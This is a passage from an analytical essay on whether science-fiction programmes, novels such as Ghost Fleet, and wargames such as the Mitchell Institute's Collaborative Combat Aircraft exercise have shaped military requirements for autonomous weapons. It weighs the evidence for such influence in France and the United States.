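A planner could read the story as a reason to buy faster and more automatic missile defences, because the side without them loses. A more cautious planner would notice that good defences on both sides did not bring peace and that the war became nuclear. Neither would learn much about the risks of the automation itself. For example, the synopsis does not mention that a hyperfortress might shoot down an airliner, a risk that any careful requirement would have to address.

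Hypervelocity also comes first in the ministry's 2023 list of priority technologies, which includes autonomous systems. A shared theme is the weakest kind of evidence that the story influenced the list, and the timing makes that influence less likely. France had announced its own hypersonic glider demonstrator, V-MaX, in January 2019, before the Red Team existed. The ministry explains the priority by pointing to weapons that were already appearing on the battlefield or in development, so the story's writers and the ministry's planners were evidently following the same news.

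### Writing about weapons that France rules out

French policy rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the ministry's ethics committee backed that position in 2021. The French term covers only weapons that act outside human command, so it is narrower than the definition used here. Officials who proposed a fully autonomous lethal weapon in the French sense would be going against their own government's policy, but a novelist with almost total freedom can write about an enemy that has one.

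Fiction lets ministry staff study a weapon that France refuses to build, without anyone having to recommend it. This is useful to a ministry that wants to keep its policy, because an adversary may well build the weapon, and French forces will need some idea of how it behaves and where it fails.

But such stories can also put pressure on the policy. If the enemy always has the forbidden technology and France always fights without it, readers will start to blame the restriction for France's defeats. "Face à l'Hydre" ("Facing the Hydra"), from season three, comes close to this. It is about a brain implant, invented in China, that gives people instant skills. Most governments try to restrict it, but a movement uses it to turn civilians into trained fighters. After an early defeat, the movement connects the fighters' implants so that they can communicate instantly, and it overwhelms the French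 army in 2045. The summary in the Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2023* does not say that France should have adopted the implant, but a reader could easily draw that lesson. If the implant were instead a swarm that needed no operators, the same plot would be an argument against human control.

The auditors touched on this problem when they listed ethics among the things that narrow the ministry's thinking about the future. According to Theatrum Belli's summary, the ministry limits some of its thinking for ethical reasons and stays within a framework that certain competitors have decided to abandon. The auditors also listed the military spending law, which ties thinking about equipment to the money available; the wish to protect France's arms industry; the loyalties of each service; and doctrines that people treat as permanent.

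The auditors' remark about ethics describes what staff feel able to think about. Someone who wants France to have autonomous weapons could quote it as official support, but none of the auditors' five recommendations asks the ministry to relax its ethical rules. A ministry can study a weapon thoroughly and still refuse to buy it. The Red Team was one of the few places in the ministry where limits on what people could consider had been partly lifted, and this did not change the limits on what the ministry could buy.

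### What the ministry did with the scenarios

The Agence de l'innovation de défense makes modest claims for the Red Team. Its director, Patrick Aufort, wrote in the report for 2022 that season two had again contributed to the ministry's foresight work. Two years later, the agency described the scenarios as a basis for discussion among people working on defence foresight, and credited them with spreading a spirit of innovation to several levels of strategic decision-making. These statements, which come from the programme's own sponsor, are evidence that people read and discussed the stories, but they do not identify a decision that the stories changed.

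The firmest link to spending is through doctoral research. The Agence de l'innovation de défense's call for 2026 thesis proposals, *AAP 2026 thèses IDEES*, lets applicants build a project on a Red Team or RADAR scenario. Those who choose a Red Team scenario must explain how to fight or prevent that type of threat in the future. If the technology does not exist yet, their approach may be conceivable rather than feasible.

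This is a fairly strong trace of the stories' influence, because an official document cites them and attaches research money to them, but it falls well short of a changed requirement. A student who starts a thesis on hyperfortresses in 2026 might finish in 2029 with a method for tracking manoeuvring missiles, which the procurement agency may or may not use. The theses would also be a small part of the agency's work, since it launched 147 research projects in 2024 alone. Applicants have to answer a question about fighting or preventing a threat, so the call favours defences over copies of the enemy's weapon, though a defence against fast missiles or swarms may itself need considerable autonomy.

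The agency also concluded that the forces needed help to use the scenarios. That is plausible, because an officer responsible for next year's armoured vehicle budget may enjoy a story about 2060 without knowing which budget line it affects. Someone has to turn the story into a problem the officer is allowed to solve, with a date and a cost, and authors are not trained to do that.

France took a much more direct route to acquiring attack drones in the same years. In his editorial for the 2023 report, Aufort cited two calls for projects, COLIBRI and LARINAE, as examples to repeat. They asked companies for remotely operated munitions, small flying weapons that an operator guides to the target. The first trials took place less than a year after the contracts, and the procurement agency was preparing to buy the weapons in large numbers. Aufort also discussed the lessons of recent conflicts and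 wrote that using imagination, through games and science fiction, had a strong impact on strategic anticipation, but he did not connect the munitions with the Red Team. As far as the public record shows, they came from observing real wars and asking industry for a product.

### The end of the trial and the start of RADAR

In 2023 the agency closed what it called a three-year exploratory phase and promised that the initiative would soon return in a new format. That format was RADAR, which the procurement agency launched on 7 November 2024 with a day of workshops at the Maison de la Radio in Paris. Emmanuel Chiva, the head of procurement, initiated it. He had run the innovation agency during the Red Team's first years, so no one had to persuade a sceptical new sponsor.

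RADAR brings in many more people. The Ministère des Armées invited students, company directors, engineers and people from the arts to work on a dystopian scenario called "France Fiction 2034", as it announced in *Anticipation stratégique* (2024). They had to identify France's present weaknesses and propose solutions, and experts then commented on the results. The scenario is set ten years ahead instead of forty, which should make it easier to connect an idea with a budget.

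In the first scenario, which has little to do with weapons, a plastic-eating bacterium spreads until plastic starts to disappear. Members of the RADAR club, who come from the ministry, industry and civil society, have used the scenario to think about health, attacks on materials, the mobilisation of skilled people in a crisis, and the resilience of French industry. The agency presents the programme as serving national resilience.

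This makes RADAR an unlikely source of demand for autonomous weapons, at least so far. It has also lost some of what made the Red Team unusual. The novelists had less to gain from any particular solution than a company director at a workshop, who has products to sell and a reason to point out the weaknesses those products would fix.

### Whether it was worth the money

The Red Team cost 5.83 million euros, or about 730,000 euros for each of its eight scenarios. The money presumably paid for the experts, the university's coordination, the illustrations and the confidential work as well as the stories. The total was small by the standards of defence spending, at about 0.6 per cent of the 986 million euros that the innovation agency invested in 2024. If the ministry had dropped a bad weapon programme because of a single scenario, it would have saved many times what the Red Team cost.

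The Red Team and RADAR together cost 8.44 million euros. The auditors compared this with the ministry's support for strategic research, which was only about 2 million euros. The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, one of France's main defence think tanks, had a budget of 4 million euros and 32 employees. In 2023 officials had proposed 23 measures to revive strategic research, at a cost of 10 million euros over four years, but the ministry had started only eight. The auditors accepted that programmes like the Red Team help to make people aware of improbable events, but they wanted the ministry to shift money towards research because the programmes' impact was so hard to measure.

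Preferring research is reasonable, because other scholars can check its claims and a country with more specialists will have someone to call when a new threat appears. But research can also have little effect. The auditors found that the ministry's foresight staff produce a great many papers and that some of their monitoring notes get no response.

The ministry counted nearly 2,200 full-time posts across its whole foresight effort in 2024, though the auditors did not consider the figure reliable. They found that the effort had not protected France from surprise. Their examples included the development of small armed drones, the high-intensity war in Ukraine, and hostility to France in Africa. They thought success depended as much on how leaders took in the information as on its quality.

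It would be unfair to blame the Red Team for missing the drones, because its brief covered 2030 onward and it presented its first full season only seven months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Still, the example shows a weakness of fiction about the distant future. Writers asked for the worst threats of 2060 tend to imagine hyperfortresses and brain implants. The weapon that surprised the ministry was a cheap aircraft carrying a small explosive, which would have seemed a dull subject to a novelist in 2019. To anticipate the next such weapon, a programme would need to ask some of its writers for cheap, unglamorous threats that are only five years away.

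### Sangar's charge and Michaud's defence

The political scientist Eric Sangar has criticised the scenarios for presenting the military as the only competent institution. "Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold", the other story of season one, supports his criticism. By 2040, nine out of ten Europeans have joined an alternative reality that suits their beliefs. The government of Big City is already failing, and it collapses in 2045 under the threat of a bioterrorist attack. The French military evacuates people on the orders of the European Union, then helps the old authorities disable the most virulent of the virtual communities over several years. Doctors, teachers, courts and journalists play no part in the published synopsis.

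But the soldiers struggle. They lack reliable information, some of the people they have come to rescue defy them, and citizens at home protest against bringing back anyone who may be infected. In "Face à l'Hydre" the army loses a battle badly, and the hyperfortress story ends without a victory. Sangar's charge is therefore too strong if "competent" means successful, but it holds up better as a point about who gets to act. In these synopses, civilian institutions mostly collapse or pass restrictions that fail, and the armed forces have to deal with the consequences.

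This bias would matter a great deal for autonomous weapons, because civilians control most of the ways to restrain them. Diplomats negotiate treaties, legislators set limits on use, and courts decide who is responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. If a story leaves these people out, the only response left to an enemy's autonomous weapon is a better French weapon. RADAR partly answers the criticism by inviting civilians to help work out the response, but so far they have worked on plastic rather than autonomous weapons.

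Thomas Michaud, who studies the role of science fiction in innovation, takes the kinder view that stories of this type aim to prevent what they describe. The programme's official purpose supports his view. The team was supposed to look for studies that would prevent a strategic surprise, and the thesis call includes the question of how to fight or prevent the threat in the scenario.

Michaud describes the purpose of the stories and Sangar describes their content, so both can be right. But "prevent" can mean several things. A ministry can try to stop an enemy from building a weapon through arms control or export restrictions, build a defence that makes the weapon useless, or build the same weapon and hope to deter its use. All three count as preventing the attack in the story, but the third adds to the number of autonomous weapons in the world. If the agency publishes the subjects of the theses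 it decides to fund from 2026, they should give some indication of which meaning it prefers.

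## Has a story ever led to an autonomous weapon?

No public document shows that a story caused a military to buy an autonomous weapon. The closest claim concerns *Ghost Fleet*, a 2015 novel by P. W. Singer and August Cole, and Ghost Fleet Overlord, a small group of uncrewed American ships. *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military*, in New Lines Magazine, reports that Singer and Cole have often said in public that the novel prompted three government investigations into military weaknesses, changes in training, testimony before Congress, and a 3.6 billion dollar uncrewed ship programme named after it. France's innovation agency has made no similar claim for its Red Team stories.

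The Navy does have ships called Ghost Fleet Overlord, but the Pentagon made them from commercial vessels and existing autonomy software, and the Navy's 2019 and 2021 announcements about them do not mention the novel. The ships are also not autonomous weapons, because the only autonomy the Navy has described testing is for steering.

### The ghost fleet in the novel

The villains of *Ghost Fleet* are the Directorate, a council of officers and business tycoons that has replaced the Chinese Communist Party. The Directorate disables American satellites and nuclear submarines, gets into weapons systems through infected microchips, attacks Pearl Harbor and occupies Hawaii. The Americans then fall back on older Navy ships that are harder to hack, as Boyer explains in *Singer ’97 Conjures World War III in the Novel Ghost Fleet*. These ships are the ghost fleet, a nickname sailors had long used for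 retired warships that the Navy keeps in reserve.

The ghost fleet in the book therefore has crews, and its main advantage is its age. In the interview *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, Singer and Cole (2025) said they had wanted to show that militaries invite disaster when they ignore human experience because of "a misplaced faith in technology". An admiral who accepted this might keep old ships in repair and inspect the microchips in new ones, but ordering warships that depend on software to steer would not fit that lesson.

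The novel includes increasingly autonomous drones, which Singer and Cole based partly on real technology. In *Q & A about Ghost Fleet*, on the novel's website, they list Chinese uncrewed prototypes and the US Navy's electromagnetic railgun among the things they researched. According to the *Ghost Fleet* page on P.W. Singer's website, every technology in the book "is real, or could be soon". If a military later buys something that resembles a technology in the book, both may therefore come from the same prototype.

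### From a draft solicitation to four ships

The Strategic Capabilities Office, which started the Overlord programme, finds new uses for the Pentagon's existing equipment. It had already worked on drone swarms and on turning the Navy's SM-6 anti-aircraft missile into a long-range anti-ship weapon. In 2017 the office and the Navy released a draft invitation for companies to bid. They wanted an uncrewed vessel that could "negatively impact adversaries in a given maritime region", according to Defense Daily's *Navy And DoD Release Draft Solicitation For Overlord Unmanned Surface Vehicle Program*.

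C4ISRNET's *A classified Pentagon maritime drone program is about to get its moment* reports that, under the draft, the ship had to carry 40 tons of payload over 4,500 nautical miles and work for 90 days without a crew to maintain it. It also had to operate in sea state 5 (waves of up to about four metres) and obey the international rules for avoiding collisions. The payloads would include equipment for electronic warfare and for attacking ships and other targets. Companies were to use commercial technology, adapt existing vessels and "mature existing autonomy capabilities".

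Overlord had plenty of earlier autonomy work to build on. In 2010, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the project that produced Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship designed to follow submarines. Sea Hunter later sailed autonomously to Hawaii and back. Congress made the Pentagon explain how the two programmes differed. In a letter reported by Inside Defense, the Pentagon's research chief and the Navy secretary told senators that Sea Hunter was meant to demonstrate long-range operations under remote human supervision, while Overlord would develop larger ships that could carry more and sail with or without a crew.

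The office started the programme in 2018 to speed up the Navy's adoption of uncrewed ships, as Fabey (2022) reported for Janes. Two industry teams converted a pair of commercial fast supply vessels. By September 2019 the teams had completed more than 600 hours of autonomy tests, and both ships had shown they could follow the rules for avoiding collisions with other vessels, according to NAVSEA's *New Phase of Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Begins* (2019).

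In March 2019, before it had Overlord's results, the Navy requested 400 million dollars to buy two large uncrewed ships in 2020. It planned to buy ten over five years for 2.7 billion. Officials told C4ISRNET that the purchase grew out of Overlord, although a Navy spokesman described the new ships as a separate effort. Rear Admiral Randy Crites, the Navy's budget director, said nobody yet knew the ships' final hull form or exactly how the fleet would command them. The Navy wanted the ships partly to find out. Because it requested the money before it had a full requirement, there is very little text in which to look for a novel's influence.

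The converted ships later made long voyages. Ranger sailed from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast in October 2020, and Nomad made a similar trip in 2021. Nomad covered 4,421 nautical miles, 98 per cent of them in autonomous mode, according to the U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021). The remaining 88 miles or so, including the Panama Canal, were under manual control. Sailors directed the mission from a centre on shore.

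On 3 March 2022 the office handed the programme to the Navy at a ceremony in San Diego (U.S. Navy, 2022). Jay Dryer, the office's director, told Seapower that his office was best at integrating mature technologies. Two more ships, Mariner and Vanguard, joined the project. The encyclopedia entry *Ghost Fleet Overlord* records that the Navy sold Nomad for 2.11 million dollars in 2024 and that the ship returned to commercial service. As of August 2025 the Navy was still using the fleet to work out tactics for future uncrewed ships, according to the U.S. Navy's *Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessels (OUSV)*.

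Development of the large follow-on ship has been slow. In August 2024, five years after the request for 400 million dollars, the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) still described the ship as in development. The Navy was requesting 54 million dollars for research on it in 2025.

Under the 2017 plan, people on larger, crewed ships would control the weapons carried by robot ships. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies uncrewed systems, warned C4ISRNET that an enemy would attack the communication links between the robot ships and their controllers. Jamming pushed the imaginary navy drone towards choosing its own targets, and it could do the same to a missile ship whose commander may be hundreds of miles away.

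### The name and the 3.6 billion dollars

Press reports on the draft solicitation call the programme simply Overlord. By March 2019 Crites was using "ghost fleet" for the planned uncrewed ships, and by October the programme's official name was Ghost Fleet Overlord. So the words came into use several years after the novel, in a service that had put it on its professional reading list. Singer and Cole may well be right about the name, but it could also have come from the old nickname for reserve ships, or from "ghost ship", a long-standing term for a ship with nobody on board. No official has publicly settled the question.

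The $3.6 billion figure is harder to explain. The Navy's five-year plan for large uncrewed ships came to $2.7 billion, and that money was for the ships that would follow Overlord. A 2018 budget document from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, *Advanced Innovative Technologies*, gives a closer match. Its yearly figures for the Strategic Capabilities Office's planned spending from 2019 to 2023 add up to $3.57 billion, but they cover all the office's projects. The similarity may be a coincidence. If the figure did come from this document, the novel has been credited with spending on missiles and drone swarms as well as Overlord.

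The shared name is the weakest kind of evidence. Singer and Cole's testimony adds to it, but they wrote the book and, as far as is known, took no part in the decision to build the ships. They also sell this kind of storytelling, so they benefit when people believe it works. Testimony from someone in the Strategic Capabilities Office would be much stronger.

There is testimony of that kind about wargaming. In December 2018 Rear Admiral Ronald Boxall, the Navy's director of surface warfare, explained why the fleet should have more small ships. He cited a study of the future fleet and said that "our war gaming shows there is value in that". He was discussing small ships in general, but he was responsible for the requirement and said what had persuaded him.

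A novel could have helped draw attention to a programme that already had its hulls, software and sponsor. Singer and Cole recall that when they began writing in 2012, most American planners were still thinking about insurgents and terrorists. An officer who has spent a weekend reading about the loss of Hawaii may listen more patiently to a briefing about uncrewed missile ships, and that could matter a great deal to a small office competing for money. Outsiders would struggle to find evidence of such help, because the Navy's ship-buying command declined to answer C4ISRNET's questions about Overlord's progress and the draft solicitation made the second phase secret.

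The novel's other reported effects are also difficult to check. It was on the reading lists of the US Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard, so officers were at least encouraged to read it, which supports a modest version of the claim about training. In the 2025 interview, Singer and Cole did not mention Overlord, even when asked which of their predictions had come true. They said their later work had helped make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments that wouldn't have been approved otherwise", but did not name one. Their company, Useful Fiction, says in its *Full Content for LLMs* that people have cited the novel as an influence on "real procurement and doctrine decisions", but does not name any either. Their case would be stronger if they named one programme and an official confirmed it.

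### The novelists who advised on missile defence

The best-known precedent is the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy, which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle brought together in late 1980. It met at the Los Angeles home of the novelist Larry Niven, and its members included Robert Heinlein and other novelists as well as engineers, astronauts and military men. They wrote papers for the incoming Reagan administration, proposing, among other things, defences in space against nuclear missiles. In a speech in March 1983, Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for such defences. Pournelle later said the council had contributed to the speech.

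Historians give the novelists a much smaller role. Donald Baucom and Frances FitzGerald, who each wrote a detailed history of the initiative, concentrate on Reagan and the people closer to him. Reagan disliked depending on the threat of retaliation. The physicist Edward Teller lobbied for new defensive weapons, and in February 1983 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Reagan that they favoured more work on missile defence. The council may still have had some indirect influence through Daniel Graham, a retired general who had worked with it and campaigned for space-based defences.

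The evidence of influence is a little stronger here than for *Ghost Fleet*, because the council wrote for the administration that made the decision. But it is a precedent for asking novelists for advice rather than for being influenced by their stories. Pournelle's group sent policy papers to a president who already wanted to hear the argument.

### Do stories make autonomous weapons seem inevitable?

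Some scholars argue more broadly that decades of killer robots in films and novels have made autonomous weapons seem inevitable, even if no single book led to a particular weapon. If so, officials might write requirements for these weapons without seriously considering whether to build them.

Teresa Heffernan, a professor of English literature, makes a version of this argument in a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), edited by Bächle and Bareis. She objects to the habit of describing these weapons as having "jumped from the pages of science fiction to reality", as a New York Times article did. The phrase suggests the weapons arrived by themselves. Heffernan would rather people asked who pays for them and who profits, and she cites a global military AI market worth $8.58 billion in 2023.

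Some of her best evidence is what officials have said. In 2016 General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke of "a Terminator without a conscience". As vice chairman, he also chaired the council that approved the services' requirements. Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to the Terminators" and those machines decide faster, even if they decide badly. Steve Olsen of the Navy's mine warfare office said the Navy was working hard to avoid a "Terminator going crazy".

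The quotations show that a film gave people with power over weapons a way to talk about them. Work's question could easily lead to demand for the capability, because it starts with an enemy that already has the machine. Olsen used the same film to describe something to prevent. Neither said the film had changed a decision, and Work could have asked the same question about faster missiles. Heffernan otherwise relies on close readings of films and plays and on the history of military funding for computing. These can show what a story means, but not what a procurement official did after watching it.

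Jascha Bareis and Thomas Bächle argue in their introduction to the book that weapons completely beyond human control are still mostly hypothetical. Definitions are vague and much of the development is secret, so people fill the gaps with images from politics, journalism and fiction. Bareis and Bächle think these images help to provoke real investments and policies. They also compared American and Chinese policy papers and statements made at United Nations talks on these weapons. They found that both governments present AI as a contest for national power and use loose definitions of autonomy that make binding rules harder to agree on. One paper written for the US Congress, for example, reported that some defence leaders thought the country might be "compelled" to develop such weapons if its adversaries did.

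This is good evidence of how governments justify autonomous weapons, and weaker evidence of fiction's influence. A policy paper that describes a race between rival powers resembles many novels, but that idea could have come from the Cold War.

The belief that autonomous weapons are inevitable could still help to bring them about. *Myth, Power, and Agency*, an essay introducing research on AI in war, calls this a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If American officials are certain that China will field autonomous weapons, they will fund their own, and Chinese officials will read the American budget and do the same. Stories may strengthen that certainty, but so can intelligence reports and company brochures, which makes the effect of stories hard to isolate. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter complains that scholars often assert that popular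 culture affects global policy but rarely use observational data to find out.

### What surveys in India and America found

For a chapter in the same book as Heffernan's, Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan had the polling company YouGov survey 510 people in India, in English, in January 2023. Most respondents knew common Western stories about military AI, such as machines escaping human control. They also named Indian films. In *Enthiran* (2010), also known as *Robot*, a scientist builds a humanoid called Chitti for the Indian army. Chitti falls in love with the scientist's fiancée. After a rival scientist installs a chip that makes it malicious, Chitti builds an army of copies of itself.

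Fifty-seven per cent said popular culture had influenced their thinking on whether to regulate such weapons. But when Bode and Mohan asked them to explain how, half of the respondents said they did not know, and another 15 per cent gave unusable answers, some pasted from the internet. Bode and Mohan sensibly decline to draw a firm conclusion. People are not very good at knowing where their opinions came from, and English-speaking members of an online panel are not typical of India's population.

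Their chapter also gives a reason to doubt that frightening films lead people to one particular view. The story of the robot uprising is known in India, yet India was the only country in a 2020 Ipsos poll where a majority, 56 per cent, supported autonomous weapons. Bode and Mohan suggest that border conflicts with India's neighbours may help explain the support, and some of their respondents hoped that using machines would save soldiers' lives.

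Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young described a survey experiment on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, using the term "killer robots" in some versions of the question. The frightening name did not increase opposition. Half of the sample first answered questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, but this reminder made no significant difference overall.

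Heavy viewers of science fiction were the exception: they were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially when the questions about films came first. These viewers may differ from other people in many ways, so this does not prove that the films changed their minds. It is evidence against the idea that these films make people welcome the weapons, although someone can oppose a weapon and still think it is inevitable. Neither survey targeted the few people who write requirements, whose opinions matter most here.

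### Stories as warnings

In Discover's *Ghost Fleet's Fiction Aims to Shape Minds on Future Wars*, Singer said that fiction sometimes gives people ideas and at other times "warns of things". Heffernan largely agrees, but she objects to readers who treat a story as a forecast. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor carves "no fate" into a picnic table, and Heffernan takes the films to mean that people can still choose differently. She also quotes the novelist Octavia Butler, who said that she simply looked at problems people were neglecting and gave them about thirty years to grow into disasters.

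Heffernan's complaint applies more to FICINT than to most fiction, because FICINT requires that the technology exist or be on its way, which encourages readers to treat the story as a preview. The same rule also makes its warnings more useful, because they concern problems a military can act on, such as where a navy's microchips come from.

Authors have little control over which warning readers take from a story. Singer and Cole say that two readers of *Ghost Fleet* misunderstood them. A Chinese officer who reviewed the book for a military college decided that they wanted to justify an American build-up for a war with China, and an American military professor took them for optimists who thought that technology decides wars.

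Sailors can still steer the Overlord ships, which switched to manual control for the Panama Canal. In a letter to the Senate, the Pentagon also promised large ships that were "optionally manned". That is close to the lesson a reader would draw from the novel, but engineers would have known to put manual controls on a 2,000-ton ship without reading it.

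## How does a wargame produce a requirement for autonomous aircraft?

An armed service has usually decided to buy a new type of weapon before the wargame takes place, and the players help it work out which version it wants, how many, and where to keep them. This is roughly what happened with the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed and partly autonomous aircraft meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. Air Force leaders told the Senate that they needed such aircraft in large numbers three months before the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, an airpower think tank in Virginia, ran a wargame about them in July 2023. The institute took that need for granted in its questions to the players, who asked for 562 of the aircraft for the first two days of a war over Taiwan.

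CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* calls the aircraft autonomous in the sense that they can take part in complex missions, including combat, without step-by-step instructions. Pilots in crewed fighters are supposed to command them. An aircraft counts as an autonomous weapon system if the pilot sends it to attack whatever enemy fighters it finds in an area, but not if the pilot picks each target.

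### The sponsor and the players

Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* reports that the Mitchell Institute is affiliated with the Air & Space Forces Association and sponsored by defence companies. The institute describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, and its policy is not to advocate for particular companies or their products. It does argue for a whole class of aircraft and for a larger Air Force budget, which the policy allows.

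*The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) gives the fullest account of the game. Mark Gunzinger is the retired colonel who complained that the services' vice chiefs traded support for one another's requirements. Lawrence Stutzriem is a retired Air Force general, and Bill Sweetman is an aviation journalist who once worked on corporate strategy at Northrop Grumman.

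The players were pilots, planners, engineers and technologists from the Air Force and the defence industry. They included Robert Winkler, a vice president at Kratos, and Curtis Wilson, a senior director at General Atomics. Both companies make uncrewed aircraft, and both men spoke when the institute launched the report. By then General Atomics was one of five companies with an Air Force contract to develop CCA, but Kratos was not.

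It makes sense to invite such people because they know what a factory can build and roughly what it will cost. Winkler's team tended to use aircraft that cost about $10 million. Wilson pointed out that an aircraft that only has to last 30 minutes can be far cheaper than one built to serve for decades. They may well be right, but neither man's employer would have gained if the game had led to a recommendation to buy no drones.

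### Three missions and ten imaginary aircraft

The scenario was a Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2030. Three Blue teams worked separately. The first had to clear Chinese fighters and radar aircraft from the path of an American air strike. The second had to protect American radar aircraft and tankers, which are large, scarce and easy to find. The third had to suppress the air defences of three groups of Chinese warships north-east of the Taiwan Strait. Each team planned the first two days of the campaign, then revised its plan for the next two weeks.

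Specialists on China played Red. The Mitchell Institute's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Operations*, a set of slides on the game, describes how they watched the Blue teams plan, looked for weak points such as bases and supplies, and devised countermeasures that would defeat the missions and inflict losses. Their main move was to fire large numbers of missiles at the big American air bases in the Pacific.

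The Blue teams could choose from existing fighters, MQ-9 Reapers and ten CCA designs that existed only on paper, within limits set by the institute. Players at an earlier game in 2022, again including people from industry, had created the designs and estimated their prices. The cheapest cost about $2 million each, and the most expensive, which could fly faster than sound, cost more than $40 million. Gunzinger and colleagues say the list was fixed because the players had no time to design their own aircraft.

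### What the teams asked for

For the first two days, the three teams together made these requests:

| Design | Main job | Number requested |
|---|---|---|
| CCA-1 and CCA-2 | Air combat, at supersonic speed | 0 |
| CCA-3 | Air combat, with six missiles | 18 |
| CCA-4 | Air combat and attacks on air defences | 18 |
| CCA-5 | Air combat, with two missiles | 402 |
| CCA-6 | Attacks on ships | 6 |
| CCA-7 and CCA-8 | Small weapons that circle until they find a target | 0 |
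| CCA-9 | Reconnaissance and communications | 30 |
| CCA-10 | Jamming | 88 |

The CCA-5, which made up about 70 per cent of the total, was the size of a long-range cruise missile and had no landing gear. A bomber or fighter would release it in the air, or a rocket would launch it from the ground, and the teams did not expect to get it back.

All three teams sent drones in ahead of most of their crewed aircraft. The team clearing the way for the strike planned to open with 110 CCA-5s and 30 jammers. Some would fly in groups of four to look like fighters on Chinese radar, so that the defenders would reveal their positions and waste missiles. The team protecting the tankers wanted its first wave to draw Chinese fighters into the air and a second wave to arrive when those fighters were low on fuel.

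For the next two weeks the teams requested 432 CCA. They now wanted more of the CCA-3 and CCA-4, mid-priced aircraft that could land, rearm and fly again. They still did not want the supersonic designs, which cost more than 40 million dollars each. They reasoned that at that price the Air Force might as well buy more F-35 fighters.

These figures are what experienced planners requested. Gunzinger and colleagues do not report how many aircraft each side lost or whether the missions succeeded, so the request for 402 CCA-5s is not evidence that 402 would have been enough or that 200 would have been too few.

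### What the players could discover, and what they couldn't

The players rejected four of the ten designs on the list. They preferred cheap aircraft for the dangerous first days of the war and better ones later. Some wanted the CCA-5's range increased from about 650 to 1,000 nautical miles so that the aircraft launching it could stay farther from Chinese missiles. They also objected to using CCA only as wingmen for crewed fighters, and suggested that drones could sometimes lead the attack with the fighters in support.

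Red's missile attacks on the large air bases also led the Blue teams to spread their drones across small sites in Japan's Ryukyu Islands and the Philippines, including some without runways.

The players could not find out whether the Air Force should buy CCA at all. The institute's slides give "an ongoing need to refine CCA requirements" as the premise of the whole series. The sample questions were about how players would use their CCA and what the most significant advantages of using them were. None covered the disadvantages or other uses for the money. Gunzinger and colleagues also write that telling Congress, industry and the public about "the need to rapidly acquire them" was a necessary step. They presented that need as part of the reason for the study, before describing any result.

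The force list had a similar effect. At the institute's prices, 402 CCA-5s would cost between 800 million and 6 billion dollars. Defense One's figures put an F-35 at about 81 million, so the same money would buy between 10 and 74 of them. Every team got drones, so the game did not test the purchase itself. To do that, the institute could have given one team the drones and another team the extra fighters, more missiles, or better defences for the air bases, and then compared how they did against the same Red team. Even then, the comparison would have been weak, because there were only three teams, each on a different mission.

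Without a fixed budget, the players also had no reason to give anything up. They agreed unanimously that CCA should add to the Air Force's planned fighters, not replace any of them. That may be sound advice, since the drones in the game often depended on crewed aircraft to launch them or to use what they found. It also suits an air force and its suppliers. To pay for it all, Gunzinger and colleagues recommend increasing the Air Force's budget by 3 to 5 per cent a year for at least a decade, which would make it 34 to 63 per cent larger after ten years.

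### How the game dealt with autonomy

The organisers told the players to assume that Chinese jamming would badly disrupt long-range radio links near the Taiwan Strait. The same assumption was enough to rule out a remote pilot in the example of the imaginary navy drone, but here it led two groups of players to different conclusions. Players in the 2022 game gave their aircraft as much autonomy as possible, while a similar group in 2023 recommended "just enough" autonomy for most of them. The 2023 players thought that one or two drones in each group could carry better radios and keep the rest in touch through short-range links, which are hard to jam.

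Demand for autonomy fell from 2022 to 2023, but the reasons the players gave were mostly about cost and time. Gunzinger and colleagues do not report any player arguing for less autonomy because a drone might attack the wrong aircraft.

The team clearing the way for the strike planned for human controllers to review what the drones' sensors had found before approving an attack. It then debated whether future drones should be allowed to "go autonomous", which it compared to firing an air-to-air missile with a booster attached. In that mode, a drone would keep searching until it found a target or was shot down, which would make it an autonomous weapon system.

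The comparison with a missile is only partly convincing. A pilot who fires a missile at a distant fighter has picked that fighter, and the missile arrives within a few minutes. A CCA-5 could stay in the air for more than an hour. During that time, a friendly aircraft might enter the area, or the pilot who sent the drone might learn something that would have changed the order.

The players did talk about some of these problems. The team protecting the tankers discussed how autonomy depends on the rules of engagement, which set when forces may fire. It also asked for drones that could identify an aircraft that does not identify itself. But the institute did not ask any team to handle a mistake. No airliner strayed into the battle, and no drone fired on an American fighter or stopped following its controllers' commands. The published tasks do not include a legal review of any attack.

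This matters because some of the plans would have made mistakes quite likely. One would have used drones as an "aerial minefield" against the KJ-500, China's main radar aircraft. The KJ-500 is based on a transport plane, so the drones would need to tell it apart from ordinary transports. That should be easy while its radar is on, but if the crew switched the radar off to avoid attack, the drones would have to identify the aircraft by its shape or movements. A Red player who was allowed to fly decoys or transports through the minefield could have shown how serious the problem was.

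No one in the wargame could test whether the autonomy would work, either. Some players thought upgrading it would be quick and cheap because it depended on software and processing power. Others replied that checking the code would cost the most. The plans assumed that this work had succeeded by 2030.

Gunzinger and colleagues nevertheless want the Pentagon to speed up policies that would let CCA fire at some "appropriate, validated targets without humans in the loop". This demand for a capability goes further than the players' recommendation of just enough autonomy. Their main argument is that the United States already has cruise missiles that find targets with their own seekers. That is a fair precedent for attacks on a particular ship or radar, but a weaker one for air combat, where both sides' aircraft are mixed together and moving fast. The proposal is not among the report's seven formal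 recommendations, which cover numbers, designs, bases, weapons and money.
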